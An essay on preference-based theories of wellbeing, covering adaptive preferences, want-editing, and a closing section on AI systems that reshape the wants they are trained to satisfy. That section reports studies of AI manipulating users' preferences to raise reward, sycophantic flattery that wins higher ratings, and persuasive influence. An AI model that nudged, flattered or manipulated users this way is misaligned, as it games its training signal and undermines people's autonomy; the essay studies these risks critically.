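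David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare the lives open to you, your informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. In *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of the paper, the writer Gwern distinguishes two ways this might happen. The informed self might live the lives in turn and remember them all. But someone who remembers being a touring musician can't find out what it is like to live in a remote village and know nothing else. Alternatively, the informed self might forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But it may then judge the lives differently from the perspective of each one, and it isn't clear which judgement should count. Sobel also suggests that the informed self might go mad, or find our ordinary lives so poor that it would wish us dead.

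Connie Rosati (1995) objects that the informed self might be a stranger. Don Loeb (1995) writes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that much of the preference account's appeal is that a person's good depends on something in that person. Rosati's view, according to Kurt Norlin's (1995) review of her article, is that someone's good must connect with what they care about. Full information might destroy that connection. A schoolteacher might love her pupils, while her informed self, after living ten thousand other lives, finds children dull. It is unclear why the teacher should take this self's advice over that of any other widely experienced stranger. Rosati also doubts that anyone could appreciate every possible life, since the traits needed to appreciate some lives may rule out appreciating others.

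Gerald Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that ideals about what sort of person to be are part of a person's motivation, so an informed self can take them into account. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument is much weaker without its requirement that the informed self never make a mistake. Mark Murphy (1999) suggests that a more modest standard of information might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's objections, though he would rather do without hypothetical wants.

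Modest information is enough for the polluted river and most everyday choices. But to find out how close someone is to the best life open to them, we have to compare their life with lives that may be unlike anything people have experienced so far. Sobel and Rosati have most reason to doubt these comparisons. If a person's informed selves would disagree about them, there may be no fact about what fraction of the best life's value that person's life has.

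### How much of a good life present wants would deliver

On the preference account, how well a possible life would go for someone depends on whether we judge it by the wants they have now or by the wants they would have if they lived it. If we judge by present wants, someone who gets 90% of what they want has, almost by definition, 90% of the wellbeing they could attain.

In Heathwood's example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. The new life will satisfy far more of your wants than the old one. Heathwood would refuse, and he doesn't think refusing is irrational, but he believes the new life would be better for him. He argues that judging by present wants gives the wrong answer in simpler cases. If you have no interest in an unfamiliar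 cuisine but would love it once you tried it, the unfamiliar meal is surely better for you.

If Heathwood is right, technology that can reshape wants greatly increases how well a life could go. Suppose a redesigned life could contain twenty times as much satisfaction as an ordinary one. Someone who gets 90% of what they want today would then have 4.5% of the satisfaction they could have had. The number twenty is only an illustration, but nothing about the human mind suggests that our present wants are the most satisfying ones possible.

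Such comparisons may not always be possible. Peter Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, discusses Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and will be very glad of her choice whichever she makes. Each possible future Simone can score her own options from 0 to 1, but a 0.9 on one scale needn't mean the same as a 0.9 on the other. Baumann concludes that there is often no best choice in such cases. Choosing a redesigned life over an ordinary one would change a person's wants far more than parenthood does.

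If hedonism is true, the gap between getting what you want and having a good life is probably large. The Swedish lottery results suggest that the things people ask for are not the main influence on their mood. Future medicine might improve mood directly, but many people might not ask for it, or might turn it down because they value a clear head. On a simple form of hedonism, they could be giving up most of the well-being available to them.

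On the objective list account, satisfying present preferences does a lot for someone who wants knowledge, friendship and demanding work, and much less for someone who wants to be left alone with pleasant entertainment. People who have learned to expect little may also want little. If the list includes autonomy, though, satisfying present preferences has an advantage over any scheme for improving people against their will.

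Parfit tentatively suggests combining the accounts. Perhaps what is good for people is to have things like knowledge, love and beauty *while strongly wanting them*, and having such things without wanting them, or getting other things one wants, is worth little. If so, the contented grass-counter wouldn't gain much from a mathematics professorship he didn't want, or from more lawns to count.

The gap is smallest if what is good for people depends on who they already are. A redesign thorough enough to replace someone's memories, loves and character might produce a different person, whose bliss would not benefit the original. This limits how much wellbeing today's people could attain, but the limit may still be very high. Most people would remain recognisably themselves after a cure for depression, a much better memory or a few extra centuries of good health.

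## Preferences adapted to limited options

People often stop wanting things they cannot get. A society could therefore satisfy nearly everything people want and still leave some of them with very little, because they have given up on the rest. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when someone has formed or weakened it in response to limited options.

### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1982), using the fable of a starving fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who judges outcomes by how far people get what they want has to say that the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get them. Elster thinks it is hard to justify excluding the fox by appealing to a preference that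 the exclusion produced.

It isn't obvious that the fox in the fable of the sour grapes does anything wrong. La Fontaine ends his version, which heads a chapter of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), by asking whether dismissing the grapes wasn't better than complaining. Elster also quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his own desire instead of fooling himself about the grapes. The fox is mistaken about the grapes, but he would have made no mistake if he had simply stopped wanting them.

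As Martha Nussbaum explains in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Elster counts a preference as adaptive only if it adjusted to the person's situation through a process they neither chose nor noticed. This excludes the preferences of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. It also excludes preferences learned from experience, which people usually keep when their situation changes, whereas someone who prefers whichever of the city or the country they live in would switch back after the next move. Elster also excludes wants that somebody else has deliberately instilled, which AI systems may make more common.

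He also offers a test. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, necessity cannot have shaped that want. Wanting to do things one is not free to do is also a sign that one's wants have not simply adapted to the available options.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks Elster's criticism of adapted preferences is too broad. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and like most people she later scaled down her hopes. Children also stop wanting to fly like birds, and are probably better off for it. She agrees with Elster that it was bad for people under feudalism not to aspire to political equality, but her reason is that they had a right to it. On her view, identifying harmful adaptations requires a view about which goods matter, as well as knowing how the preferences formed. The preference account of wellbeing was meant to avoid relying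 on such a view.

### Sen and Nussbaum on deprivation

Amartya Sen's version covers people who never wanted what they lack. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he argues that people who see no prospect of anything better often reduce their desires to match what they can get, which spares them disappointment. He adds that inequalities last partly because the people at the bottom come to accept them as legitimate.

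Some writers had observed that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would talk about her family's or not understand the question. They concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply to her. Sen replies that she can be ill or underfed whether or not she thinks in those terms, and that politics and paid work can sharply change how she sees her own position. He would judge how well off she is by what she is able to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame.

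Nussbaum's examples come from women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and were denied promotion. She didn't complain, because she took this to be how things were. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She always thought the abuse was bad, but she didn't see it as a violation of her rights. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women lived in a village with no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they washed more often, protected their food from flies, and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

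### The Singur survey

The best-known evidence for adaptation comes from a 1944 health survey, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, identify it as B. D. Lal and S. C. Seal's survey of Singur, near Calcutta. According to Nussbaum, who takes the example from Sen, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, and no widow chose "indifferent". Widows in India tended to be worse fed and in worse health than others, so Sen concluded that they had quietly accepted their condition.

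Other explanations are possible. Girls in Bengal often married much older men, and custom discouraged widows from remarrying, while widowers could remarry more easily. The men who stayed widowers were probably older and sicker than the widows. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in health surveys one member of a household often answers for another, so in-laws may have given some of the answers recorded for widows. The count of exactly zero also looks odd, and may reflect how the interviewers used the categories as much as how the widows felt.

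The claim that widows were especially deprived is hard to check. *Widowhood and poverty in rural India* uses later national data on household spending and reports no evidence that widows were concentrated in poor households. That result depends on how much larger households are assumed to save by sharing, and assuming even small savings changes it for widows living alone. Spending per head also doesn't show who within a household gets the food and medicine, which is the inequality that concerns Sen.

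Sen also argued more broadly that people with little education or medical care often fail to recognise illness. Kerala has India's highest literacy and longest lives, yet its people report the most illness, while people in Bihar, which has very poor schools and medical care, report the least. But when Srinivasan and colleagues tested the idea on individuals, using a national survey from 2014, they found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. They also cite work by S. V. Subramanian and colleagues (2009), in which Indians with no formal education had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the previous fortnight as people with post-secondary education.

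These findings count against the idea that disadvantaged people generally under-report so much that they look healthier than others, but they don't rule out under-reporting. If poor people fell ill twice as often as rich people and reported only 70% of their illnesses, while the rich reported all of theirs, the poor would still report 1.4 times as many. The data are also mixed. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Kerala by Dilip (2002), in which the highest-spending people were 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending.

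In India's 2004 national survey, reported illness was 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers, the reverse of the gap in Singur. Indian widows' perceptions may have changed over the sixty years between the surveys, or the Singur figures may never have been a good guide. In any case, the survey measured beliefs about health rather than preferences, and a widow who failed to recognise her illness might still have wanted very much to be well.

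### Objections to the concept

Donald Bruckner (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He thinks a preference should be judged by how the person appraises it on reflection. For example, a student who fails to get into medical school might train as a nurse and come to love nursing. Her preference adapted to her limited options, but if she endorses it on reflection, there seems to be nothing wrong with it.

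Reflective endorsement is weaker evidence when deprivation has affected the standards people use to judge their wants. Jayamma might have thought carefully about her wages and still concluded that they were simply what women earned.

Harriet Baber (2007) doubts that most of the famous cases involve adapted preferences. A woman who stays with a violent husband may be choosing the best option she has, since she could lose her home and income if she left. She would prefer a life without violence, so the preference account can explain why she is badly off. This reading fits Vasanti well. It may fit Jayamma too, since she could have minded her situation without complaining. It fits the women in Andhra Pradesh less well, because according to Nussbaum they did not realise that anything was wrong.

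If Baber is right about most deprived people, abundance would largely solve the problem by itself, because they would take the better options as soon as they had them.

Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they do not mind being disabled, and some philosophers explain this away as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) objects that this reasoning assumes its conclusion, because people treat contentment as suspicious only if they already believe that the condition is bad. She considers contented people's testimony some of the best evidence about whether it is bad. She argues that the philosophers' reasoning could also be used to dismiss people who are glad to be gay or female in a society that treats them badly.

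Barnes's objection is strongest when the dispute is about the value of a way of living. It is weaker against the example of unsafe water, because the women were missing a fact. They didn't know that water carries disease, and their testimony changed when they learned it.

Serene Khader (2011) tries to keep the concept of adaptive preferences without implying that people who have them lack autonomy, since they may be reasoning well within a bad situation. She calls a preference adaptive only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person would probably give it up with better conditions and a chance to think it over. Outsiders who suspect that a preference is adaptive have a reason to discuss it with the person, who may persuade them that they are wrong. Their suspicion is also partly testable, because it implies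 that the person would probably give up the preference if conditions improved.

### When scarcity ends

An age of abundance would improve conditions for billions of people, and the experience of Andhra Pradesh suggests that many of their wants would grow. As wants grow, satisfaction can fall even while life improves. Nussbaum says discontent in the village went "way up" after the programme. Suppose a villager wanted five things and had four, and now wants ten and has six. She has 60% of what she wants instead of 80%, but she is better off. So the share of people's wants that a society meets can be a poor measure of progress.

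Elster's test also misses some adaptations that outlast the conditions that produced them. A woman who left school at ten because her family needed her wages might have no wish to study at sixty, when she is free to study or not. By his test, necessity has not shaped her preference, though it may well have done so fifty years earlier.

Early scarcity can also make people want too much of something. Nussbaum retells an example that Richard Brandt took from a newspaper advice column. A man who grew up fatherless in the Depression became wealthy but still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save more. Brandt compares him to rats that hoard food after going hungry. Brandt thinks such desires would weaken if people repeatedly and vividly attended to the facts. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy and regards it as free of value judgements. Nussbaum replies that calling the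 desire for money "exaggerated" is already a value judgement.

More wealth may do little to change preferences that depend on beliefs about who deserves what. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that for most of the time since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. They attribute these arrangements to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. John Stuart Mill, whom Nussbaum quotes, thought that men had used education to make women want to submit. A much richer society could still educate women this way.

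Even without oppression, what people want depends partly on what they already have. Nussbaum cites the legal theorist Cass Sunstein on the endowment effect, in which people value an object more once they own it. A government therefore cannot simply find out what everyone wants and divide resources accordingly, because the initial division will change some of what people want.

Most of the harm from adapted preferences may be small if people can revise their choices later. The danger is greatest when choices are permanent. Someone who has always been poor might happily trade a permanent claim on resources in space for a house and a pension. Twenty years later, with better health and more education, they might have many uses for what they gave up.

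### Editing one's own wants

Future technology may also let people change their wants directly. Elster would not call a change adaptive if the person planned it, so his worry about hidden causes does not apply. But a planned change can leave someone just as far from a very good life.

Suppose a composer has satisfied her preferences for a comfortable life, which have a combined strength of 40, but not her preference to write great music, which has a strength of 60. She is getting 40% of what she wants. If she took a drug that removed the ambition, she would get 100%. If we instead add up satisfied preferences and subtract frustrated ones, the drug raises her score from 40 − 60 = −20 to 40, while keeping the ambition and fulfilling it would raise her score to 100. By this second measure, the drug is a large improvement on failure but leaves her with less than half of what success would have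 brought. An entire society could satisfy 100% of its preferences by removing the ambitions it hadn't fulfilled.

It is hard to say whether the composer should take the drug. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about, such as having a first child or, in an imagined case, becoming a vampire. People can't make these choices by imagining how much they would like each outcome, because they don't know what it would be like and their preferences will have changed. Paul suggests choosing partly on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Wanting to discover this is a reason to have a child, but probably not to take a drug that leaves the composer less curious.

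Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes making decisions using a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. Suppose the composer's present self scores life after the drug at 0.4, and her contented later self would score it at 0.9. Without the drug, her present self scores her life at 0.7 and her later self would score it at 0.6, because some of her hopes will fail. If both selves get half the weight, the options tie at 0.65. If her present self gets more than half, she should refuse the drug, and if it gets less, she should take it, but the calculation doesn't determine what the weights should be.

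It also assumes that the two selves' scores are comparable, which Baumann denies for both happiness and preferences. How happy people judge themselves to be depends on their sophistication, their standards and the range of experiences they know. Someone who has forgotten what it is like to finish a good piece of music may call a quiet afternoon perfect. Baumann disagrees with Phillip Bricker and Krister Bykvist, who say people should choose the life with the higher overall degree of preference satisfaction. If "degree" means a percentage, that rule favours the drug and would favour nearly any edit that replaced wants that are hard to satisfy with easy ones.

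Like Baumann's Simone, the composer would probably be glad of her choice either way, so gladness afterwards is weaker evidence that a change was good. Nussbaum thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not go back, but the composer wouldn't go back either. The difference may be that learning about clean water left the women's ability to judge intact, whereas the drug removes the concern that would have made the composer object. But parenthood also changes people's concerns, so the distinction is hard to draw clearly.

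### Correcting other people's wants

Showing that a want is unreliable does not show that anyone else's judgement is better. Mill thought that lords adapt to being superior just as vassals adapt to being inferior, and Nussbaum adds that privileged people get used to others looking after them. The wants of the officials who would correct other people's wants are therefore also shaped by their position, and these officials usually have more to lose from a change.

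Offering people more options is the remedy that requires the least confidence in anyone's judgement. If critics are wrong about an adaptive preference, people can decline the new option, and the only loss is the cost of providing it. Baber's argument supports this remedy because she thinks people already want something better. Barnes's argument supports improving conditions for disabled people, along with believing what they say about their lives. Nussbaum would go further and write certain opportunities into constitutions whether or not people ask for them, but she would not have governments make people use them. For example, a woman guaranteed the ability to eat well could still choose to fast.

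Information and discussion are more intrusive, because someone has to decide what to teach. Nussbaum accepts that the programme in Andhra Pradesh relied on an idea of what a good human life contains. Sen expects education and political movements to change how deprived people see themselves, and Khader wants outsiders to work out any changes with the people concerned. Persuasion can also do harm. If the government had taught the villagers about clean water but never supplied any, they would have been more frustrated and perhaps no healthier.

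None of these arguments requires overriding what adults want for their own lives. Nussbaum rejects the view, which she calls platonism, that people's actual desires are irrelevant to what is good for them. She thinks that desires deserve some weight because people are active, striving beings, and that respecting people means taking account of what they strive for.

Irreversible editing of preferences is the hardest case, because one free choice can prevent all later ones. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, since that would give up the freedom that justifies leaving people alone. A law could similarly allow people to remove their ambitions only if they could restore them later. Such a law might achieve little, though, because a composer who had removed her ambition would not want it back. An edit that wore off after ten years would avoid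 this problem, because she would have her old wants back, and remember life without them, when she chose whether to renew it.

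## Preferences changed by the AI systems that serve them

The composer who takes a drug to lose her ambition decides to change what she wants, but AI systems could change people's wants without anyone deciding that they should. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score measures user satisfaction, it rises when the system gets better at supplying what users want, but also when users come to want things that are easier to supply.

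### A two-step example

Suppose an assistant helps a user who wants A, such as an evening out with friends, and succeeds 60% of the time. It could first nudge the user towards wanting B, such as an evening of short videos, which it can supply 95% of the time. Before the nudge, the user quite likes videos but values B only 0.3 times as much as A.

By the user's present preferences, not nudging is worth 0.6 and nudging is worth 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, less than half as much. By the preferences they will have after the nudge, when B matters to them as much as A does now, nudging is worth 0.95. They will then sincerely say that the assistant has never served them better. Parfit's drug addict is an extreme case of the same thing.

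Comparing 0.95 with 0.6 assumes that the present user and the later one can be measured on a single scale, which Baumann would question. A company that counts clicks or ratings makes this assumption anyway, because it counts each click the same whichever version of the user makes it.

Whether nudging scores better than leaving the user alone also depends on how many sessions the training score covers. If nudging uses up the whole first session and earns nothing there, it scores 0.95 × (*n* − 1) over *n* sessions, while leaving the user alone scores 0.6 × *n*. Nudging scores lower over two sessions (0.95 to 1.2), slightly higher over three (1.9 to 1.8), and much higher over a hundred (94 to 60). Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the system can learn to nudge without anyone at the company intending it.

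Some nudges make users better off even by their present preferences. A user who already valued B at more than 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, of A would do better with a reliable B than with an unreliable A.

### Which version of the user should count

The worry that AI systems will change the preferences they serve began with recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show people. Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a system optimised to satisfy users' future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Training a system to consider only users' immediate responses doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards misleading headlines that users click at once and are disappointed by later. YouTube explored training over longer periods partly to avoid such clickbait, but a longer period also leaves more time for changes in users to raise the system's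 score.

Russell also co-wrote *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which puts the problem into a general form. The standard mathematical model of an AI making decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores every step. In the paper's version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. The same step can then get one score from the person as they are now and another from the person they might become.

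In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores each exposure at −100 before he believes the theories and at +100 afterwards. An AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure will convert him if it has at least three rounds, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it gets by leaving him alone. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second to the first. If the AI can get a higher average score once the person has changed than it ever could before, changing them maximises its total score over a long enough period, however low the scores are at first.

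They compare eight objectives that a designer might give the AI:

| Objective | How it scores the AI's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the wants the person has at each moment | Rewards early changes that bring higher scores later |
| Final reward | By the wants the person ends up with | Ignores any objection the earlier person would make |
| Initial reward | By the wants the person starts with | Can freeze those wants, or lead the person into a life they come to hate |
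| Natural shifts reward | By the wants the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current wants, provided that the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By current wants, one step at a time | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
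| Privileged reward | By one set of wants that the designers think correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of wants the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues say that final reward resembles how companies train chatbots. People compare finished replies and pick the better one, so by the time they judge a reply, the chatbot may already have flattered them or hidden something from them.

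Initial reward, which counts only a person's original wants, is the closest match to satisfying everyone's present preferences. It can serve people badly, even though a system seems to gain nothing by changing their wants. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when training starts, the best policy by his initial wants is to keep exposing him to them, and to convert him back if he ever stops believing. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he knows it wouldn't make him happy. An AI serving that ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates the life, then keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

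The last objective, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as good as having no AI. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. In the two-step example, this rules out nudging the user towards videos, because today's user values the nudge at 0.285, less than the 0.6 they would get without it. If today's user valued B at 0.7 of A, the nudge would be worth 0.665 to them and would be permitted. The rule is sensible where it permits anything, but it would also rule out a good deal of teaching and therapy, because some people would rather be left alone until they have had them.

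These are toy cases with numbers chosen to make each rule fail. They show that no objective on the list is right in every case, but not how often each would go wrong in practice. The model also cannot directly represent people's wishes about how their own wants should change. Alice, another of the paper's characters, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders some. If her first request included a wish not to be talked out of it, it seems the assistant should give that wish some weight when deciding whether to place the order. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation, and point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

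### Flattery

The best recent evidence that users reward a system for influencing them comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

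Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other version, or 25% higher. Their willingness to apologise or make amends was half a point lower, or 10%. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

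Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more willing to use the same AI again. In a preprint of this work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would be training it to flatter, even if no user asked for flattery.

These experiments measured people's opinions of one conflict, and their stated intentions, straight after the exchange. A man who becomes surer that he was right to shout at his sister may still want to be on good terms with her as much as before. The experiments also compared two kinds of AI, so part of the gap may come from the blunter chatbot persuading people to apologise. Sycophancy also seems to leave factual mistakes in place. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot moved more of novices' wrong beliefs to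 neutral or correct ones.

### Persuasion

Sycophantic chatbots reinforce views that people already hold, but AI can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

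Ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, and the winners of an earlier persuasion tournament raised it by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, with weeks of notice, about eight hours of paid research and cash prizes. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

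AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it. Earlier findings are mixed on whether tailoring messages to the individual adds much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study that found messages significantly more persuasive when matched to a person's psychological profile, and another that found only small effects from personalisation.

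Someone who changes their mind about a policy after hearing new information has probably not changed what they basically want. A voter who wants shorter hospital waits may move from opposing a reform to supporting it because they now believe it will shorten waits. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, but the donors may have cared about children all along. If the information is accurate, such persuasion can even help people get what they want.

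### Handing over judgement

Field data can show how people use AI outside the laboratory, when they choose their own topics and aren't paid to take part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Another AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, to replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or to take over actions that express the user's values. In the most severe cases of the second kind, for example, a user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.

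Severe cases of each kind were rare, occurring in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations. Distorted beliefs were the most common, at 0.076%. Including moderate cases, though, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had this potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments.

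Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (roughly 720) and of actions that went against the user's values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had sent messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which the AI had distorted a user's value judgements.

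This last result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers relied on signs such as regret, which someone whose values have shifted completely wouldn't show. Such data would miss the user in the two-step example, who is now happy with videos. To find changes like that, researchers would have to follow people for months and compare their trade-offs with those of similar people who don't use an assistant. They would also need to give both groups the same facts, to check that any difference didn't come only from different beliefs.

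### Other influences on wants

An obvious reply is that parents, friends, schools, advertisers and religions already shape what people want, usually without their permission. A person with no outside influences would have hardly any preferences to satisfy. It would therefore be odd to object to an AI assistant's influence simply because it is influence.

But most of these sources aren't scored on how satisfied the person is afterwards. A friend who introduces you to climbing isn't rated on how much you enjoy it, and so has no reason to steer you towards an easier hobby for a better rating. Advertisers do have an incentive to steer people's preferences, but they rarely spend hours a day in private conversation with their customers. There are also many friends and advertisers, and they influence people in different directions. If a handful of AI systems advise hundreds of millions of people,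 a small bias in one of them could shift the preferences of a large share of the population in the same direction.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers align an AI system with the norms that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, instead of with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate those norms. Medicine is a useful comparison, because patients depend on doctors for both treatment and information, which gives doctors plenty of opportunity to manipulate them. The profession responds with training and rules about patients' autonomy and interests, and doctors aren't judged only by how pleased their patients are. Norms for a role can also permit good influence that ParetoUD would forbid. For example, teachers are supposed to give pupils new interests, even if the pupils would rather stay at home.

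Nobody has long experience of general-purpose AI assistants. The parties would have to agree on how far an assistant should act like a doctor, a friend or a search engine, and they might disagree about this for the same reasons that they disagree about how to live. Some of them will also have been talking to AI assistants for years by then.

### The character of AI systems

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, expect AIs to shape their users' ethical views, both directly and through other people whose own AIs have influenced them. They approach the problem through the AI's character, which they define as a set of stable behavioural dispositions, such as honesty or obedience, that affect how an agent handles ethically significant situations. One disposition they think valuable is encouraging users to think carefully about their values and not to commit themselves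 to one narrow worldview.

MacAskill and Davidson also discuss the main objection, that competition will decide what AI systems are like. If users prefer flattery, companies that supply it will win customers. They reply that competition leaves companies some freedom, since assistants already differ, and that some improvements would lose a company very few customers. Users might find it mildly annoying when an AI encourages them to reflect, but not annoying enough to switch to another.

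That is partly an empirical claim, and the sycophancy experiments offer some evidence about it. A 9% difference in rated quality is modest, and a company might well accept it. But the live-chat participants didn't compare assistants side by side and had no other assistant to switch to, so the experiment doesn't show how many would leave. Small differences in ratings can also have large effects when developers train on millions of ratings. MacAskill and Davidson's case seems stronger for behaviour that matters only rarely, such as what an AI does in a constitutional crisis, than for the flattery that users meet every day.

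*AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI systems should sometimes act to benefit people other than the user, even if this makes them slightly less helpful. It proposes that companies choose uncontroversial drives of this kind and be open about them. In a conversation about a family quarrel, such an assistant might point out how the user's sister probably felt, even if the user hadn't asked. The remark might change what the user wants to do next.

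### Help with reflection and manipulation

People often go to an AI without a settled view. MacAskill and Davidson describe someone who asks how to vote but has only weak opinions about the candidates and how to think the question through. Many different replies would satisfy this person, so the AI will influence them even if it gives them what they want.

A person's approval doesn't show whether an AI has helped or manipulated them. Requiring approval in advance would rule out helping people learn to value things they now dismiss, and accepting approval afterwards would count successful manipulation as help. It also isn't enough for the AI to tell the truth. A voter who receives 300 accurate words in favour of one candidate every few seconds has no time to check them and may never hear the other side. To help the voter, the AI would also give the best case against the candidate they are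 leaning towards, at a speed that lets them think.

Researchers could measure part of this. In the Cheng and colleagues preprint, the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's perspective. An adviser who raises more considerations makes it easier for a person to disagree with the adviser. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* similarly suggests that an AI should raise an important ethical consideration the user has missed, without pressing it. It reports, very tentatively, that current systems did this too little. Sharma and colleagues are warier of AI advice about values. They think that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering them even if it means well.

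Telling users about the influence may not protect them much. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, believing that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to people's judgements. But participants were told only who had supposedly written the reply, and a warning that it was designed to flatter them might have done more. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tests such a warning on simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic fell into confident false beliefs much less often, but sycophancy still raised the risk above that from the chatbot's ordinary mistakes alone.

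Changing the assistant's incentive might do more than a warning. In the two-step example, reviewers could grade the accuracy and balance of the assistant's advice instead of the user's satisfaction. If the assistant then earned the same score whether the user ended up wanting A or B, it would gain nothing by nudging the user. But the reviewers would have their own views of what counts as balanced, and the company would still notice which users kept coming back.

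The user can also test the new preference if they can get away from the assistant for a while. If they spend a month without it, see their friends again and still prefer the videos, the preference is more likely to be one they would keep on reflection. The test works less well if the nudge happened years ago, because the friends may have stopped inviting them.

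## Unused resources and how value grows with scale

Suppose nobody has manipulated anyone's wants, and everyone gets what they want. Giving everyone alive a megawatt would take about two parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's output, and Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the part of the universe humanity could ever affect contains about 10²² stars. If people use only that much energy, they will use roughly 2 × 10⁻³³ of what is available. How much that matters depends on how the value of a future grows with the resources people use well.

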